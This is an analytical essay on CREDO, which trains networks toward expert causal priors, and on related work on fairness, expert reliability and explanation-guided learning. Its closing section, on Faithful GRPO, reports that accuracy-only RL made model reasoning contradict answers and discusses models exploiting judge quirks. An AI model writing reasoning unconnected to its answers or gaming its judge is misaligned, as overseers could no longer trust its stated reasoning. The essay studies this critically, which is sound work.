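The team also tested the two formulas outside the range of the training data. For log(1 + 2x) with x between 1 and 2, the mean squared error was 0.073 for CREDO and 0.094 for ERM. For sin(x) + eʸ with y between 1 and 2, it was 20.29 for CREDO and 21.75 for ERM. As a baseline, using the true formula but treating every input above 1 as 1 gives an error of about 0.098 for the logarithm and 5.6 for the other formula on evenly spaced test values. If the published errors are in the formula's own units, CREDO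 extrapolated the logarithm a little, but both networks did far worse than the baseline on the second formula.

### Fairness

A zero prior on race or gender is meant to make a network treat people alike. Kancheti and colleagues tested this by measuring disparate impact. They set everyone's attribute to the disadvantaged group, then divided the resulting rate of favourable predictions by the rate when everyone's attribute was set to the advantaged group. A value of 1 means the attribute makes no difference to the overall rate.

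| Data | Attribute | ERM | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Gender | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Law school | Race | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MEPS | Race | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| COMPAS | African American | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | Asian | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| COMPAS | Native American | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The ratio improved in five cases out of six, but for African American defendants the change was negligible, and for Asian defendants the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Yet the RMSE for the same input had dropped from 0.092 to 0.018, which should mean that being Asian had almost no effect left. These figures could both be right for at least two reasons. Race enters as a yes/no input, and a slope near zero at 0 and at 1 doesn't guarantee that the outputs at those values are equal. And if many defendants' scores are close to the threshold for a favourable prediction, a tiny remaining effect can move a lot of them across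 it. In either case, the effect curve can look fine while decisions become less equal, so anyone who cares about the decisions has to check them directly.

On Boston Housing, the team compared CREDO with two standard algorithms for fair classification, which both repeatedly retrain a classifier on reweighted data. Exponentiated gradient combines the resulting classifiers, and grid search picks the best one. The team set zero priors for two sensitive inputs, the proportion of Black residents and the percentage of residents of "lower status".

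| Method | Accuracy | Parity difference | Effect: lower status | Effect: Black residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.23% | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 77.50% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Grid search | 86.50% | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| CREDO | 86.27% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The parity difference is the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, so lower is better. CREDO, which trains for small direct effects, has the smallest ones, and it beats grid search on parity at nearly the same accuracy. Exponentiated gradient gets much closer to parity but loses almost 11 points of accuracy. CREDO did not reach its target for lower status, where an effect of 0.23 remained.

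### Wrong priors

All of these experiments assume that the expert's prior is correct. Kancheti and colleagues also tested incorrect priors, and the results suggest that accuracy does little to reveal them. On MEPS, they trained a network towards a slope of 3 for race, when a fair slope would be 0. If that slope holds on the logit between the input's two values, changing a person's recorded race multiplies the predicted odds by about 20. The network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy. The loss was the same on Boston Housing, where the team considered the priors correct, so its size didn't show which network had been given the absurd prior.

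In another test, where the true slope was 2, they trained networks towards a range of slopes. Training towards the true slope gave the best accuracy, 87.60%, compared with 87.00% for ERM. This is encouraging for the parameter search, which relies on accuracy to find the right curve. But if the team measured accuracy on 2,000 cases, which would fit the percentages, the gap is 12 cases, and the standard error of each accuracy would be about 0.75 points, more than the 0.6-point difference between them.

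### How reliable experts are

The CREDO paper left checking priors to future work, and three of its four authors later took up part of that problem. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) asked what kind of causal knowledge one can safely take from an expert. Their main finding was that even a perfect expert can give a wrong answer about direct effects if the question leaves out the other variables. This also applies to CREDO, although they studied arrows between variables and not the shapes of effects.

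In one example, smoking damages the lungs and lung damage causes respiratory disease. Someone who asks an expert only whether smoking causes respiratory disease will hear "yes" and draw an arrow between the two. If lung damage is also in the data, that arrow is wrong, because the whole effect passes through lung damage. The question causes this error even though the expert knows the facts. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that asking a perfect expert about every pair of variables in this way adds one false arrow for each pair in which one variable affects the other only indirectly.

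The causal order, meaning which variables come before which, always stays the same. Smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not lung damage comes between them. If there are no hidden common causes, the order is also enough to estimate total effects from data, because one can adjust for every variable that comes before the supposed cause.

CREDO uses the controlled direct effect on all the real data sets, but an expert who says that big engines lower mileage has probably answered a question about the total effect. To supply the prior that CREDO needs, the expert would have to imagine a bigger engine in a car with the same weight, horsepower and other input values. This becomes harder as the number of inputs grows.

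When people or language models answer questions about one pair of variables at a time, their answers can form cycles, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, so no causal order fits them. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask about three variables at once, forbid cycles within each triple, and settle each pair by majority vote over all the triples that contain it. They recruited 15 annotators with undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality. On a seven-variable network about lung disease, pairwise questions produced an average of three cycles, while triples produced none. However, a stand-in expert with access to the true graph settled tied votes in the triple condition, so the human results are an upper bound on performance. Even with this help, an average of 1.33 arrows in the true graph ran against the final order.

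Asking GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, about pairs of variables in a 20-variable medical network produced a graph with more than 3,000 cycles. Asking about three variables at a time, with GPT-4 as the tie-breaker, produced an order that contradicted only one true arrow. Feeding such orders into algorithms that learn causal graphs from data usually reduced the error in estimated effects. However, the paper's table shows that adding the order to one algorithm raised the error from 0.20 to 0.30 on a small cancer network, although the paper calls the improvement unanimous.

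Vashishtha and colleagues don't expect language models to help with entirely new variables. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025), which comes from a separate line of work, adds that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, such as from "cause" to "influence". An expert who estimates the slope of an effect has even more room for error than one who only says which variable causes which, and none of this research measures how often experts get the slope or shape of an effect right.

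### Evidence from another group

*Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) could offer independent support for priors on effects. It describes a causality-informed neural network (CINN). An algorithm first learns a causal graph from the data, and experts correct it. The network's layers then follow the graph, so that it predicts intermediate variables from their causes as well as the final outcome. A penalty of the same form as CREDO's can be added for known effects. In practice the priors mostly gave only the direction of an effect, such as "more crime does not raise house prices", so the expert did not have to choose a slope.

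CINN had a lower prediction error than nine other training methods on all five data sets, but CREDO was not among the nine. On three of the data sets CINN used no priors on effects, so its overall success is evidence for using the graph. The evidence about the priors comes from Boston Housing and a wine-quality data set, where Zhang and colleagues added expert knowledge step by step.

| Step | Boston: mean squared error | Wine: mean squared error |
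|---|---|---|
| Before any expert corrections | 0.187 | not given |
| After correcting the graph | 0.0906 | 0.7049 |
| After adding priors on effects | 0.0822 | 0.7032 |

Correcting the graph halved the error on Boston Housing. The algorithm had drawn the percentage of lower-status residents as an effect of other variables, so the network had to predict it. After the correction, it could read the percentage from the data. The priors on effects then lowered the error by another 9%. On wine quality, they lowered the error by 0.2%, a change far smaller than the spread of 0.011 between test runs.

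There is reason to doubt that the priors caused the 9%. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the weight of the penalty made hardly any difference, which they attribute to the penalty being very small compared with the rest of the training objective. A penalty that small should have little effect. The pattern of gains is also odd, because the prior on how crime affects house prices lowered the error by 0.0004, while priors on a different variable lowered it by 0.0022. CINN is therefore weak evidence that such priors improve prediction. The experiments measured only prediction error, so they can't show whether the priors made the network's causal effects more accurate.

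In the Boston experiments, "prior" also has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues required that a higher percentage of lower-status residents should not raise predicted house prices, because they believe that it lowers real ones. Kancheti and colleagues required the same input to have no effect, because they wanted a fair model. Data could in principle refute the belief about real prices, but the fairness requirement is a demand on the network and can be reasonable even if that belief is true.

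## Whether shaping explanations changes what a model relies on

CREDO depends on the broader idea that people can train a network on its explanations as well as read them afterwards. Kancheti and colleagues introduce this idea in a footnote, where they say they use "effects" and "attributions" interchangeably. People usually compute attributions after training. But if an attribution is the same thing as a learned causal effect, it is a property of the function f, and training can change it like any other property of f.

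### What Balasubramanian has said

In his May 2022 talk, Balasubramanian posed the question of what causal attributions a trained network has learned for the 2019 paper, and whether a network can learn and keep causal relationships that people already know for the CREDO paper. He repeats both questions in *Causality in Explainable AI* (2023) and summarizes CREDO as matching a network's effects to "effects we want it to learn". That phrase covers both true effects and effects that someone wants for fairness.

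In *Toward Explainable Deep Learning* (2022), Balasubramanian distinguishes post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, from ante-hoc methods, which build the ability to explain into training. He argues that ante-hoc methods make it easier to hold a model to account, because a post-hoc system may predict with one module and explain with another, making it hard to assign responsibility for errors. He describes CREDO as integrating causal priors into a model's attributions "during training itself", so that the model's input-output relationships capture what experts know.

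Calling this steering a network's reasoning would be a stronger claim than Balasubramanian makes in the article or either talk. The closest wording is the title of two 2024 talks, listed in his *Curriculum Vitae* as "Moving Beyond an Afterthought: Toward Learning via Explanations".

The difference matters because CREDO's penalty does not depend on how a network computes its output. A network that computes 2x as x + x and one that computes it as 3x − x have the same effects everywhere, so they receive the same penalty. In the 2022 slides, Balasubramanian lists this property, called "implementation invariance", among the standard requirements for attribution methods.

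### Earlier work on training explanations

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published the basic idea in 2017 in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Kancheti and colleagues left that method out of their experiments because CREDO reduces to it when the prior is zero, so they expected identical results. In 2020, Rieger and colleagues also penalized explanations that disagreed with prior knowledge. By Kancheti and colleagues' account, that method can impose a zero attribution but not a rising curve or any other shape. Srinivas and Fleuret had already trained a student network to match the slopes of a teacher network in 2018.

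CREDO let the target be any differentiable curve, for either a direct or a total effect. The earlier methods for zero and rising effects didn't distinguish between direct and total effects. The field has since grown, and *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys it under the name "explanation-guided learning".

The case for training on explanations holds only if the attribution describes what the network uses, training on it changes the network's predictions as well as its explanations, and networks whose learned effects match the true causal effects predict better.

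### Does the attribution describe what the network uses?

CREDO's attributions are slopes of the network itself, so they are exact. Some other methods fit a simpler model to imitate the network, and that imitation can be wrong.

But the slope at a single point can miss an input's effect. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to $50,000 and stays flat above that. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the slope is zero, even though the score would have been lower at $20,000. Balasubramanian made this criticism himself in slides from 2022. He faulted gradient-based attributions for violating "sensitivity", which requires a nonzero attribution for an input whose change alters the prediction. He also wrote that asking how much a small change to an input would affect the output is "not a causal analysis".

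Yet CREDO trains on gradients. The justification is Proposition 4.2, which states that the average slopes at all values of an input together determine the whole effect curve. In the credit example, the slopes below $50,000 would reveal the effect of income if the data include people who earn that little. Where the data have gaps, the slopes can miss an effect. For the same reason, a network can satisfy a zero prior on a yes/no input even though that input still affects its output.

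Even a perfect attribution describes only the network. In a 2023 talk, Balasubramanian gives the example of a network that predicts heart disease from blood pressure, even though BMI may influence both.

### Does training on it change the predictions?

A measure often becomes less informative once people use it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, schools judged on test scores may teach to the test. Similarly, a network trained to give certain explanations might learn to produce better-looking ones without changing how it makes predictions.

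This is a danger when separate modules predict and explain, because training could improve the explaining module without changing the predicting one. CREDO's slopes are those of the prediction function itself. If the slope for calories is 0.5 BMI points per 100 calories throughout a 400-calorie range, the predicted BMI must be 2 points higher at the top of the range than at the bottom.

Related methods for images also change predictions. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, 2023) shows a photograph of a waterbird on land, which an ordinary model classified as a landbird with 97% confidence. After training with boxes that mark the relevant object, the model classified it as a waterbird with 87% confidence. This is only one picture, but the different answer shows that the training changed more than the explanation.

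Kancheti and colleagues found that CREDO can impose quite different effects on the same heart disease data, as it matched each of several slopes they assumed for cholesterol. Goodhart's law still applies in one respect. A rising curve for cholesterol is some evidence of a pattern in the data when it comes from an ordinary network, but in a network trained with CREDO it may only reproduce what the expert asked for.

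The penalty also applies only at the training records, so the network can behave differently elsewhere. An auditor should therefore use a test that the training didn't target, such as the comparison of decisions on COMPAS, which revealed a problem that did not show up in the effect curves.

A network can also start relying on other inputs in place of the one with the prior. In an invented example, past decisions depended entirely on which of two equally large groups a person belonged to, coded 1 or −1. Neighbourhood, also coded 1 or −1, matches group for 95% of people. Ordinary training gives group a weight of 1 and neighbourhood a weight of 0, so the average predictions for the two groups differ by 2. A zero prior on group removes its weight, but the best remaining predictor uses neighbourhood as a proxy, with a weight of 0.9. The average predictions still differ by 1.62, which is 81% of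 the original gap.

CREDO depends on the same kind of substitution when it works well. With the runners, fixing the weight on calories at 0.5 moves the weight on running to −1, which is correct because running lowers BMI. The penalty controls only the inputs that have priors, and ERM determines which other inputs compensate. A second zero prior, on neighbourhood, would remove the remaining gap, but the expert would first have to recognize neighbourhood as a proxy.

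### Do true effects give better predictions?

Kancheti and colleagues expect matching true causal effects to help a model on new kinds of data, because causal relationships stay the same when other things change. Balasubramanian makes the same argument in the 2023 slides, asking why the causal structure matters if a model fits the data perfectly and answering, "It only fits this data perfectly".

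This is convincing for the runners, where the inputs include the other cause of BMI. If a cause is hidden, however, the true effect can predict worse. In another invented example, X is the dose of a drug, U is the severity of a patient's illness, and Y is the patient's later health, all measured relative to a typical patient. The records don't include U. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug, so

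X = U + e  
Y = X − 2U

where e stands for everything else that affects the dose. U and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect of raising the dose by 1 is to raise health by 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = e − U. The dose in the records therefore carries no information about health, because the benefit of a higher dose exactly cancels the effect of the greater severity it indicates. The best prediction ignores the dose and has a mean squared error of 2, the variance of e − U. A network with the true slope of 1 is off by −2U, so its mean squared error is 4.

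If a hospital instead sets doses independently of severity, with the same variance of 2, the network with the true slope is still off by −2U, so its error is still 4. The network that ignores the dose is off by X − 2U. Because X and U are now independent, its error is 2 + 4 = 6.

| Slope the network uses | Error on ordinary records | Error when doses are set independently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
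| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 (the true effect) | 4 | 4 |

If a share q of future patients get a dose that doesn't depend on severity, a slope of q gives the lowest overall error. The true slope therefore predicts best only if nobody's dose depends on severity, and it beats a slope of zero only if q is more than half. But a doctor who wants to know what a higher dose would do needs the true slope, whatever q is. In *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, Balasubramanian leaves open whether correlation "has its place" in attribution. In this example, correlation helps predict a patient's health but would mislead a doctor choosing a dose.

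CREDO's accuracy on ordinary test data is mixed. Kancheti and colleagues report small losses in the main experiments, but small gains on the income data (81.2% against 80.72% for ERM) and the Titanic data (81.30% against 80.99%). On the synthetic MEHRA data, with priors on the controlled direct effect, CREDO reached 82.00% and ERM 80.75%. ERM was slightly ahead on car ratings, where the strongest correlation already agreed with the prior. All these test records came from the same source as the training records, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone intervenes. The tests with noisy and unfamiliar inputs come closer to testing this, but neither reproduces a change like the hospital's, in which an input stops depending on a hidden cause.

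### Written reasoning as a training target

Kancheti and Balasubramanian have since worked on a very different kind of explanation, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained models that reason this way to answer questions about images, often about where things are. Both this method and CREDO start from the problem that training for accuracy alone can produce right answers for bad reasons, and both also use training to shape the explanation. The paper doesn't cite CREDO, so the connection is an interpretation.

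The main experiments first train Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate about 45,000 examples of reasoning from a larger model. They then train it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes five responses, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

When the score depended only on correct answers and formatting, accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to about 65% over 1,000 training steps. But the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The abstract gives the latter figure as 24.5%, but the rest of the paper uses 26.1%. In one case, the model's reasoning supported "lamp", but it answered "box".

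Faithful GRPO (FGRPO) still maximizes accuracy, but under three constraints:

- Consistency: a language model reads the reasoning and the answer, without the image, and judges whether the answer follows. It should follow in at least 95% of cases.
- Semantic grounding: a model that can see the image checks each sentence that describes it. On average, at least 95% of these sentences should be accurate.
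- Spatial grounding: a formula compares the boxes that the model places around objects with the correct ones. The average score should be at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

The first two constraints count only responses with correct answers. Otherwise the model could satisfy them by giving wrong answers that match coherent reasoning, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

Each constraint has a weight λ, which starts at 1 and changes after every batch of questions:

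λ ← λ + 0.05 × (target − average score)

The weight on consistency must stay between 0 and 5. If only 75% of responses in a batch are consistent, it rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If all of them are consistent, it falls by 0.0025. The weight therefore increases for constraints that the model fails to meet, but CREDO's weight λ₁ stays the same throughout training.

FGRPO also puts accuracy and each constraint on a common scale within the group of five responses before it adds them up, so that a score with a wide spread doesn't drown out the rest. Kancheti and colleagues compared several versions:

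| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 65.16% | 26.12% |
| Consistency and spatial grounding added to the reward | 64.97% | 4.22% |
| Consistency and spatial grounding multiplied into the reward | 63.47% | 19.61% |
| FGRPO, consistency only | 66.16% | 0.54% |
| FGRPO, fixed weights | 66.32% | 1.11% |
| FGRPO, adaptive weights | 67.16% | 1.73% |

Fixed weights had already removed nearly all the contradictions, so the adaptive weights were not the cause. Their benefit was 0.84 points of accuracy.

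More than half of the overall gain in accuracy comes from one benchmark, MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.71% to 49.28%. MindCube also had the highest contradiction rate under accuracy-only training, at 57.1%. OmniSpatial ranked second in both contradiction rate and accuracy gain. This pattern supports the view that better reasoning leads to better answers, although accuracy fell slightly on two of the seven benchmarks.

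The share of accurate statements about the images rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, short of the 95% target. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks contain different questions and the team evaluated the models with a different judge from the one used in training. Changing the judge was sensible because a model can learn to exploit quirks of the judge used to train it. But a second judge that checks for the same properties may miss some of the same errors.

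### Does the reasoning produce the answer?

A slope is a property of the prediction function, whereas written reasoning is a separate output that may not affect the answer. FGRPO's judges check whether the text fits the answer and the image, so a model that recognizes a lamp, writes an accurate argument for "lamp" and answers "lamp" gets full marks even if the argument had no influence on the answer.

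The reasoning is a possible mediator between the image and the answer, so it matters causally only to the extent that the image affects the answer through it. FGRPO rewards agreement between the reasoning and the answer, which can occur whether or not the image has such an effect.

The paper contains some evidence that writing out the reasoning changes some answers, though here for the worse. Before the team trained it further, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 64.17% of the time when it answered directly and 59.71% when it had to reason first. The 3-billion-parameter version fell from 60.54% to 57.34%. Another 2026 paper by four of the five authors states a similar finding in its title, which Balasubramanian lists as *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. But the accuracy figures compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show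 that the answer depends on the content of the reasoning. The contradictions suggest that it often doesn't, because when the reasoning concludes "lamp" and the model answers "box", the answer can't have come from that conclusion.

FGRPO may have removed the contradictions by training the model to base its answers on its reasoning. It may instead have made the model better at writing reasoning that fits the answer it would have given anyway, which earns the same reward.

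To help tell them apart, one could keep the image, rewrite the reasoning to argue for "box" instead of "lamp", and let the model answer again. If the answer changes to "box", it depends on the text. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because a good model might detect that the new argument doesn't match the image. Repeating this test over many responses would estimate the controlled direct effect of the reasoning on the answer, with the image held fixed. The main experiments in *Faithful GRPO* don't include such a test. The fall in contradictions from 26.1% to 1.7% is strong evidence that the reasoning now agrees with the answer, but only weak evidence that it produces the answer.
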